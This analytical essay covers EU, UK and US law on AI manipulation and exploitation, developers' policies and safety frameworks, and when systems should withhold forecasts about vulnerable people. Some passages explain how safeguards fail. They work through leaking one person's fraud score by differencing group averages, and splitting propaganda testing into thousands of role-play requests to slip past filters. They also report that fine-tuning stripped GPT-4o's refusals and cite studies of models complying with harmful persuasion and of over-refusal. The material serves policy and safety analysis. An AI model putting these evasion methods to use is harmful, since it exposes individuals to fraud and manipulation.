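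The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI that manipulate people (Article 5(1)(a)) or exploit their vulnerabilities (Article 5(1)(b)). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that both bans aim to protect people's ability to make autonomous decisions, which Susser and colleagues thought manipulation harms most.

Each ban has four elements, all of which must be present.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
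|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Supplying or using an AI system | Supplying or using an AI system |
| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect | Materially distorts behaviour by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision | Materially distorts behaviour |
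| Harm | Significant harm has happened or is reasonably likely | Significant harm has happened or is reasonably likely |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets each element of the bans, but they do not bind the courts. The guidelines apply the bans to developers as well as to the businesses that use their systems, and open-source systems are not exempt.

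The European Commission interprets the method requirement in Article 5(1)(a) broadly. A technique can be manipulative even if the person notices it, provided they can't control or resist its effect. So if the company that sells diamonds made from ashes used AI to write to the bereaved, it could not rely on its openness alone. The manipulation doesn't have to be intentional either. The guidelines cover systems that learn manipulative techniques because human feedback rewards them, as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment did with its simulated users. A chatbot that only gets facts wrong is usually outside the ban if its developer has warned users and taken suitable precautions.

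A practice is prohibited only if its effect goes beyond ordinary persuasion. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, persuasion is likely to be lawful if the system is transparent, makes free and informed consent easier and complies with other laws. Regulators normally ask how the technique would affect an average member of the targeted group. If a system tailors its manipulation closely to one person, they can consider the effect on that person instead.

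Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. How significant it is depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Draining Joan's savings would be significant harm, but selling her a good kettle at a fair price almost certainly would not, however the salesman timed his pitch.

Many commercial cases fall between those two. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot told a customer who was short of money to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. An airline that used such a chatbot in Europe might well be exploiting the customer's economic situation, and the advice could easily change what the customer did. It is unclear whether losing $270 is significant harm. A regulator would have a stronger case if the airline had done this to thousands of poor customers.

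Breaking either ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The European Commission thinks authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, partly because the fines are so large.

### What the digital omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus. The regulation left both of these bans unchanged and added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The new bans began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

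The omnibus also postponed stricter rules for many "high-risk" systems. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* gives December 2027 as the new date for high-risk uses such as education and employment, and credit scoring is in the same part of the Act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the postponement did not suspend the existing bans.

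The bans on sexual images set out developers' duties more clearly than the ban on exploitation does. If a system could foreseeably produce the forbidden material, its developer must have reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Union mentions training a system to refuse as one example. For manipulation and exploitation, developers must rely on the Commission's guidelines, which call for feasible and proportionate measures against foreseeable misuse.

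At the same time, the Commission proposed a second omnibus on data and cybersecurity, which included changes to the GDPR's definition of personal data and its rule on automated decisions. If these changes became law, they could narrow some of the rights described above, so anyone relying on those rights may want to check the proposal's current status.

### Advertising and unfair selling

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms such as social networks can't target advertisements by profiling people with data the GDPR treats as sensitive, and they can't show children advertisements based on any profiling. The largest platforms must also offer a recommender that doesn't use profiling, so Joan could ask for a feed that doesn't depend on predictions about her. But the Act wouldn't stop a shop from emailing its own customers, and its advertising rule for adults doesn't cover profiling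 based on loneliness unless that reveals sensitive data.

Ordinary consumer law may protect Joan better, because it applies whether or not the seller uses AI. Under EU law, a seller may break the law by knowingly exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair a customer's judgement. The diamond company's letters fit this description quite well. UK law recognises that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances, as well as their age or health. The competition regulator can fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

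The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices. It must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A casino's argument that customers can avoid injury by ignoring a bonus would be much less convincing if it chose a customer because its own records showed that person could not ignore one.

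In December 2024 the FTC accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of unfairly selling inferences about people's medical decisions, politics and religion, which it had drawn from their movements. The company settled.

Some states go further. Washington's health privacy law covers health information that a company infers from other data, including with machine learning, and lets people sue. Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data. In Minnesota, people can challenge certain important decisions based on profiling and ask what they could have done to get a different result, much as Dun & Bradstreet's customer could. Texas's law on manipulative AI would not stop a business from using AI to find lonely people, because it covers only systems that someone designs or uses intending to encourage self-harm, violence or crime.

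### A seller asks for the loneliest customers

Suppose a Dublin company sells garden rooms for €20,000. A sales manager pastes the names, ages and customer service transcripts of 500 people into a chatbot and asks it to rank them by loneliness. The manager explains that the sales team will ring the loneliest on Sunday evenings.

| Legal question | Likely answer | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Is each person's rank personal data? | Yes | Little |
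| Is it sensitive data? | Sometimes | How clearly it must reveal a condition such as depression |
| Does the company have a lawful ground for making it? | Probably not | How a court would weigh its interest in finding buyers |
| Is the ranking an automated decision under SCHUFA? | Probably not | Whether being chosen for a sales call is a significant effect |
| Can customers ask to see their rank? | Yes | How much explanation they can demand |
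| Does Article 5(1)(b) ban this use? | Possibly | Whether loneliness counts, and how much harm follows |
| Would the sales calls be unlawful? | Possibly | What the callers say and whether loneliness impairs the customer's judgement |

The company would probably have the most trouble showing a lawful ground for this use of the calls. People who rang about a broken door would not expect the company to search the call for signs of loneliness. It can't rely on consent either, because none of them agreed to this. Even if a court in Dublin adopted the Court of Appeal's objective test, the company would still lack consent, because a general box about marketing is not specific or informed consent to a loneliness ranking, whatever the customer was thinking.

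The AI Act is harder to apply. Loneliness alone probably doesn't count as a "specific social or economic situation", because anyone can be lonely. Age does count, so the company would be at greater risk if most of the people ranked highest were in their eighties. The company could also argue that the chatbot only produced a list and a human salesperson did the persuading. A regulator could reply that using AI to find the people least able to refuse is itself exploitation. The argument about harm would then depend on whether customers wanted what they bought and could afford it.

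The company would be the main target of any claim, since it chose the purpose and supplied the data. The sales manager would normally be acting on its behalf, and nobody can sue the chatbot. The developer's responsibility depends partly on the type of account. If the company has a business account, the developer usually handles the data on the company's instructions, and the GDPR requires the developer to tell the company immediately if it thinks an instruction breaks the law. Having the chatbot decline the request and explain why could be a practical way to do that, although no court has said so. With a consumer account, the developer may make more of its own decisions about the data and so carry more responsibility.

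The developer could also be liable under the AI Act if its system was reasonably likely to be used for exploitation and it had done little to prevent this. A developer that prohibits such uses and trains its model to refuse obvious requests has a good defence. If the manager had falsely said the calls were to check on customers' welfare, the company would still be responsible for how it used the ranking, but it would be harder to blame the developer for the model's answer.

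A charity could ask for the same ranking to decide whom to visit. It would still have to follow the GDPR, but it would have a better case for using the data, and the visits would be unlikely to cause significant harm.

If the seller and its customers were in an American state without a general privacy law, the seller could probably make the ranking legally. The FTC could still act, but it would have to show that the calls were deceptive or met its test for unfairness. Neither European nor American law clearly requires the chatbot to refuse the seller's request, so the chatbot's developer has to decide whether it should.

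## How a system can withhold, and what AI developers require

The law mostly leaves the choice to developers, who can do more than have a system answer in full or refuse. The system can hold back part of a forecast or give it only to some people. These are the main methods, with Joan's fraud score as the example.

| Method | What the asker gets | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | A plain statement that the system won't estimate Joan's risk, perhaps with general advice | Any use of this system's forecast |
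| Group-level answers only | How common fraud is among people like Joan | Picking Joan out of a list |
| Coarser scores | "Above average" instead of 12% | Fine ranking of customers |
| Answers only to the forecast subject | The full score, if the asker is Joan | Strangers and sellers seeing it |
| Verified access | The full score, if the asker passes a check of identity and purpose | Anonymous misuse |
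| Answers tied to a protective purpose | A safeguard, such as a delayed payment, without the score | Reuse of the score for selling or fraud |

### How each method fails

A fraudster refused by one system can ask another. Refusal also leaves honest people without help unless the system offers something useful, such as advice on blocking scam calls. Open refusal therefore works best when few other systems could answer and general advice covers most of what honest people need.

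Group-level answers can leak individual scores. Suppose a bank's chatbot will give the average risk for any group of ten or more customers. A dishonest employee asks about ten of Joan's neighbours and gets 4.3%, then asks about the same ten plus Joan and gets 5.0%. Joan's own score is

11 × 5.0% − 10 × 4.3% = 12%

The bank can prevent this by adding a little random noise to each average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the averages are still useful, but the employee's estimate for Joan now has an error of

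√((11 × 0.5)² + (10 × 0.5)²) = 7.4 points

which makes it almost worthless. However, if the chatbot adds fresh noise every time, the employee can ask both questions 100 times, average the answers and cut the error to 0.7 points. The bank also has to limit repeated questions, or give the same noisy answer each time.

Coarser scores offer little protection. In the six-question fraud study, 12.5% of people in the top third reported a fraud within four years, compared with 6.3% of all participants. A fraudster who knew only who was in the top third would find about twice as many victims per call as by calling at random. Joan's daughter loses more than the fraudster does from a coarse score, because she needs a realistic probability to decide how much to interfere. The best reason to give a coarse score is that the forecast is too uncertain to support a precise one.

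To give the score only to Joan, a system must be able to recognise her, which a general-purpose chatbot usually can't do. A bank can check her identity, but the customers who most need help may never ask for their scores. A man with early dementia, for example, may not think he has a problem. The bank could also give his score to relatives with legal authority over his money, but relatives commit some of the financial abuse of older people.

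Verified access can still be misused, because knowing who people are doesn't reveal what they will do. Epsilon's sales staff knew their clients and sold them the lists anyway. A bank can reduce this risk by recording who looks up which scores. An investigator who opens 500 scores in a day without having 500 suspicious payments to review should have to explain why.

Asking people why they want a score does little to stop liars, so it is better for the system to respond with a protective measure than with the score. The bank's software could delay Joan's unusual payments without showing anyone her score, and a fraudster who triggered the delay would gain nothing from it. This fails if the safeguard reveals the score, as it would if the bank delayed payments only for high-risk customers and branch staff could see the delays. It also doesn't help relatives who need the forecast itself to make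 a decision.

### Second-order guardrails

Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 would rank anti-vaccine posts that it refused to write. They proposed that AI companies add "second-order guardrails", which would block people from using a model to run simulated tests of harmful messages, with exemptions for content moderation and research. The researchers told OpenAI and Anthropic about the problem three months before publishing. Neither company appears to have responded publicly or announced such a guardrail.

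Such a guardrail would have to recognise both that a message is harmful and that someone is testing it. Tests are hard to recognise because a propagandist never has to ask which message works best. Instead, each request can ask for one imaginary person's response to one post, which looks like harmless role-play. To compare 50 posts using 200 imaginary people for each, the propagandist sends 10,000 of these requests and averages the answers in a spreadsheet.

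A filter that reads one request at a time would probably miss a user who pairs the same false claim with hundreds of invented people, but the developer could find the pattern in the account's records. Second-order guardrails therefore depend on monitoring accounts as well as training models to refuse. The exemptions depend on verified access, because a moderator's 10,000 requests would look the same as a propagandist's.

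Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a company had adopted the proposal. Bickley points out that companies can change or retire their models without notice, which makes experiments on them hard to repeat. If a newer model declined to rank the vaccine posts, the cause could be a deliberate guardrail or a side effect of other training.

### What the developers' rules cover

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to its products, including businesses that build on Claude and their users. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, has published a machine-written summary of the version that took effect on 12 November 2026. According to the summary, businesses that use Claude for recommendations in areas such as credit, insurance and medicine must have a qualified person review the recommendations and must disclose that AI was involved. This might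 apply to a bank that lets Claude recommend freezing Joan's account. It probably wouldn't apply to a seller deciding whom to ring, because sales calls aren't among the areas listed.

The policy's rules on manipulation also leave gaps. ConductAtlas (2026) quotes a clause from an earlier version that bans products using "deceptive techniques with the intent of causing emotional harm". The company that sells diamonds made from ashes could comply with that clause while exploiting grief, because it hides nothing and intends to make sales, not cause distress. Anthropic's rule on politics goes further. *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape* reports that in 2025 the company relaxed its ban on campaign material but kept a ban on "voter and campaign targeting". A campaign could break this rule just by asking Claude which voters were easiest to sway.

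Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude deals with forecasts mainly through general principles. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and to choose the best response across all of them. Under this approach, Claude should decline some tasks even if only one asker in a million would misuse them. It should help with others even if most askers mean harm, because the possible harm is small. This is close to the rule of comparing benefit and harm across all askers.

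The constitution also limits what businesses can make Claude do to its users. They can restrict its help, but they can't have it create false urgency or exploit users' emotions against their interests. That should protect a widow who is talking to the diamond company's chatbot. It gives less protection to the 500 widows on the company's list, who aren't using Claude and have to rely on Claude's general concern for other people.

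OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar gap between politics and sales. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the February 2025 version, which prohibits models from helping with targeted manipulation of political views. The spec also restricts sensitive personal data but lets models transform material that the user supplies. A model might wrongly treat ranking a spreadsheet of mourners as a transformation, like sorting it by surname, but the ranking adds a judgement about each person that was not in the spreadsheet.

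OpenAI's usage policies come closest to covering prediction itself. The October 2025 version bans using the company's services to exploit people's vulnerabilities. It separately bans classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, which includes profiling them and inferring sensitive attributes. A seller who ranked customers by loneliness would break this second ban even if nobody contacted them. Read literally, the ban would also stop a bank from using an OpenAI model to find customers who need protection.

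None of these rules clearly covers a forecast of which false message will work best on the public, because the forecast doesn't profile any individual and the person asking may never target one.

### Persuasion as a catastrophic risk

Some developers also have separate rules for abilities that could cause disasters. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out what the company must test and what safeguards it needs before releasing a model. In the first version, published in late 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, biological and other weapons, and models acting autonomously, and graded each risk from "low" to "critical".

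In April 2025, OpenAI announced a revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The revised framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but no longer tracks persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects that the company did not even keep persuasion in a lower category for risks that need more research.

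OpenAI gave several reasons. It said the Model Spec already prohibited using its products to manipulate political views, and that it had safeguards to enforce this. It also thought that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and that persuasion did not meet its new criteria for tracking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, those criteria require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.

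The severity criterion would exclude nearly everything that could happen to Joan, because OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The $23.7 million that one Epsilon client took is about a ten-thousandth of that amount. A framework about disasters can reasonably leave out such frauds, but then something else has to deal with them.

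According to I-COM's *OpenAI*, OpenAI now relies on its terms of service and on monitoring for violations after release, instead of assessing persuasion beforehand. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), suggests that OpenAI may now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Monitoring is a sensible way to find a propaganda network, which needs many accounts and a lot of text, but it is much less likely to detect someone asking which of five letters would get the most replies.

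Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework for severe risks in September 2025. Under the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over the course of its interactions with people, and this could reasonably cause additional severe harm. Before releasing such a model to the public, the company must produce a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Possible safeguards include further safety training, monitoring and user identity checks.

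Google calls its threshold for manipulation exploratory and may change it substantially. It recommends only moderate protection against theft for a model that reaches it, because manipulation would cause harm slowly and society could defend itself. This reasoning is fair for propaganda, which people can answer, but less true of fraud, where a victim may lose everything within hours.

The threshold also has the same gap as OpenAI's original category, because it concerns models that change people's minds by interacting with them. A model that chose scripts and targets for human callers might never interact with a victim, so it could do a lot of damage without clearly reaching the threshold.

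When Google assesses the remaining risk, it can consider whether other companies' public models have the same ability and weaker safeguards. This makes sense for a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

### Tests of what models agree to do

A written rule protects people only if the model follows it. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), a test published by the research organisation FAR.AI, measured how often models agree to try to persuade someone of something harmful. The researchers instructed one model to persuade a user of a claim, while a second model played the user and a third judged whether each message attempted persuasion. The 600 claims ranged from "cake is better than pie" to encouragement to kidnap people for ransom.

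Many leading models complied. GPT-4o-mini tried to talk a user into attacking strangers in a crowd with a wrench, and Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining ISIS. GPT-4o refused only 10% to 40% of the time on plainly harmful topics, depending on the type of harm. Claude 4 Opus was more cautious but still attempted persuasion in about 30% of the most ethically fraught cases.

Developers can improve these results quickly. After Kowal and colleagues told Google what they had found, willingness to persuade on extreme topics fell by more than 50 percentage points in a newer version of Gemini 2.5. But extra training on harmful examples can quickly remove safeguards. After the researchers trained GPT-4o this way, it almost never refused to persuade, even on torture and mass murder.

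More recent results vary by company. In a 2026 comparison of six consumer chatbots, Claude and ChatGPT resisted every type of prompt for health disinformation, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini had substantial weaknesses.

A model may try to manipulate people and fail, so Google DeepMind (2026) measures willingness and success separately. Its researchers randomly assign people to a model explicitly steered towards manipulation, a model without explicit steering, or a comparison group without AI, then check how the participants' attitudes and behaviour changed.

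These tests all measure what a model will say to the person it is trying to influence, not whether it would help somebody else choose a target or a message, as GPT-4 did when it ranked the vaccine posts. Kowal and colleagues' test would be easy to adapt for this. A researcher could take the claims a model refuses to argue for, give the model five ready-made arguments for each, and ask it which would convince the most people.

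There is less evidence about needless refusals. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2 completely refused 38% of them, and GPT-4 refused about 6%. Both models are now very old. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the filters on three large cloud platforms, counting safe prompts they block as well as harmful ones they let through.

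A useful test for forecasts would pair requests that share most of their words. One person might ask which signs suggest that a bereaved father is being cheated, and another might ask which bereaved fathers on a list would be easiest to cheat. A model passes if it answers the first and refuses the second. Refusing both would show that it avoids the topic even when the request is safe, while answering both would show that it doesn't recognize the danger.

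### Limits of withholding

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that some precisely defined rules cannot be enforced perfectly on models that can produce text of any length. A filter can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if some algorithm can always decide whether an output breaks the rule. For these rules, no such algorithm exists, so a filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

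The proof does not predict how often real filters make mistakes. Real chatbots have a maximum text length, so a perfect filter could in principle exist as an enormous list of allowed and forbidden answers. In practice, the bigger problem is that nobody can precisely define "an answer that would help a fraudster", because the same words can help one person protect a parent and another rob one. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* also warns that a token human approval step is not responsible oversight. An employee who approves 2,000 scores a day is unlikely to notice the one request that should be refused.

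Users can also get around a rule by splitting a harmful question into innocent ones, or by using an open-weight model, which made similar message forecasts in Ashokkumar and colleagues' tests. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media* (2026) describes a forecasting method that needs no training data and very little expertise. Models playing particular Serbian participants predicted those people's reactions to social media posts with a score of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If people had liked half the posts and the models' errors were evenly balanced, the models would have been right about 64% of the time.

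That accuracy is poor for any one person but could be valuable to someone running thousands of simulations. A developer's refusal does little to prevent this kind of forecast. Refusal is more effective when only the best models can make the forecast, and a bank can do more still when the forecast requires records that only the bank holds.

### Five requests

A daughter writes that her father sent $200 to a prize draw last year and now gets several letters a day. She asks how likely he is to lose money again. The system should answer with evidence about people in his position. In the American postal inspectors' trial, 28.6% of past payers who got no warning paid again within about four months. That is much better evidence than a percentage made up from her description, so the system should say that it isn't giving a personal estimate and explain why.

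It should then suggest that she talk to him about the letters and that they ask his bank about delaying large payments. A fraudster pretending to be a daughter would learn that people who have paid once are good targets, which fraudsters already know. If the same user then describes a dozen other elderly men and asks which is most at risk, the system should stop comparing them unless it has good reason to believe the user is protecting them.

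Suppose a marketer uploads 500 names from death notices and asks an AI system to rank them by how likely each person is to buy a memorial diamond this month. The system should refuse. The stated purpose is to sell to people while grief makes them easier to persuade, so the system doesn't need to guess whether the marketer is lying. It can offer to write an honest catalogue page for customers who contact the company themselves.

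The marketer might try again by renaming the date-of-death column "days since event" and asking for an ordinary sales forecast. The system should ask what the event is, since the column could also refer to a customer's last order. A marketer who lies may still get the ranking, but the deception makes the developer much less responsible. A hospice deciding which families to ring first could have a good case for a similar ranking under verified access, because it would be offering support.

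A moderator has 10,000 posts containing false claims about vaccines and enough staff to check 500 a day. The moderator asks the system to rank them by how much harm they will do. A reasonable estimate of a post's total effect is

views × predicted drop in willingness to get vaccinated

A post with a million views and a predicted drop of 0.1 points would score 100,000, while one with 20,000 views and a drop of 2 points would score 40,000. The widely seen post should come first, although the other is more persuasive.

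The platform already has each post's view count, so an anonymous moderator can do a decent job without the forecast. The system can still help by identifying the false claims and drafting replies. If the platform has passed a check, the system should provide the full ranking, ideally inside the moderation software, where it only changes the order in which staff see the posts.

The system should be more careful about explaining the ranking. Scientific American's *AI Tool Predicts Whether Online Health Misinformation Will Cause Real-World Harm* describes an analysis in which certain phrasing in Reddit posts predicted that people would reject COVID vaccines. A list of such phrases could help moderators find dangerous posts sooner, but it could also help propagandists write them. The software can apply the list without showing it to everyone on the moderation team.

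If a user pastes in a month of their own messages and asks how someone might manipulate them, the system should answer frankly. It might point out that the user refused three favours, then agreed to each when the other person sounded hurt, and suggest waiting a day before reversing a refusal. It should be much less confident about the user's personality, which models infer poorly from text. If a business later uses the same system to sell something to this person, the system should not use what it learned from the messages to make the sale.

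If the messages are a conversation with a former partner and the user mostly asks what would make the partner give in, the user is asking for a forecast about someone else's weak points. The system should answer as it would if a stranger asked for it, but it can still help the user with their own side of the conversation.

If a firm lists the software on its servers and asks which to repair first, the system should give a full answer. Suppose a test server has a flaw with an EPSS score of 60%, and the payroll server has one with a score of 9%. If only the payroll server is connected to the internet, the firm should usually repair it first, because attackers can't easily reach the test server.

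An attacker could submit a victim's list and pretend to own the servers. The attacker would learn little from the repair order beyond what the public scores already show. The risk is greater if the user then asks the system to break into the payroll server to see whether the flaw is real. The system should then ask for proof that the user controls the server, for example by choosing a code and having the user place it there. A professional tester could also apply to a scheme such as Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which, according to ConductAtlas, adjusts the company's safeguards for authorised work.
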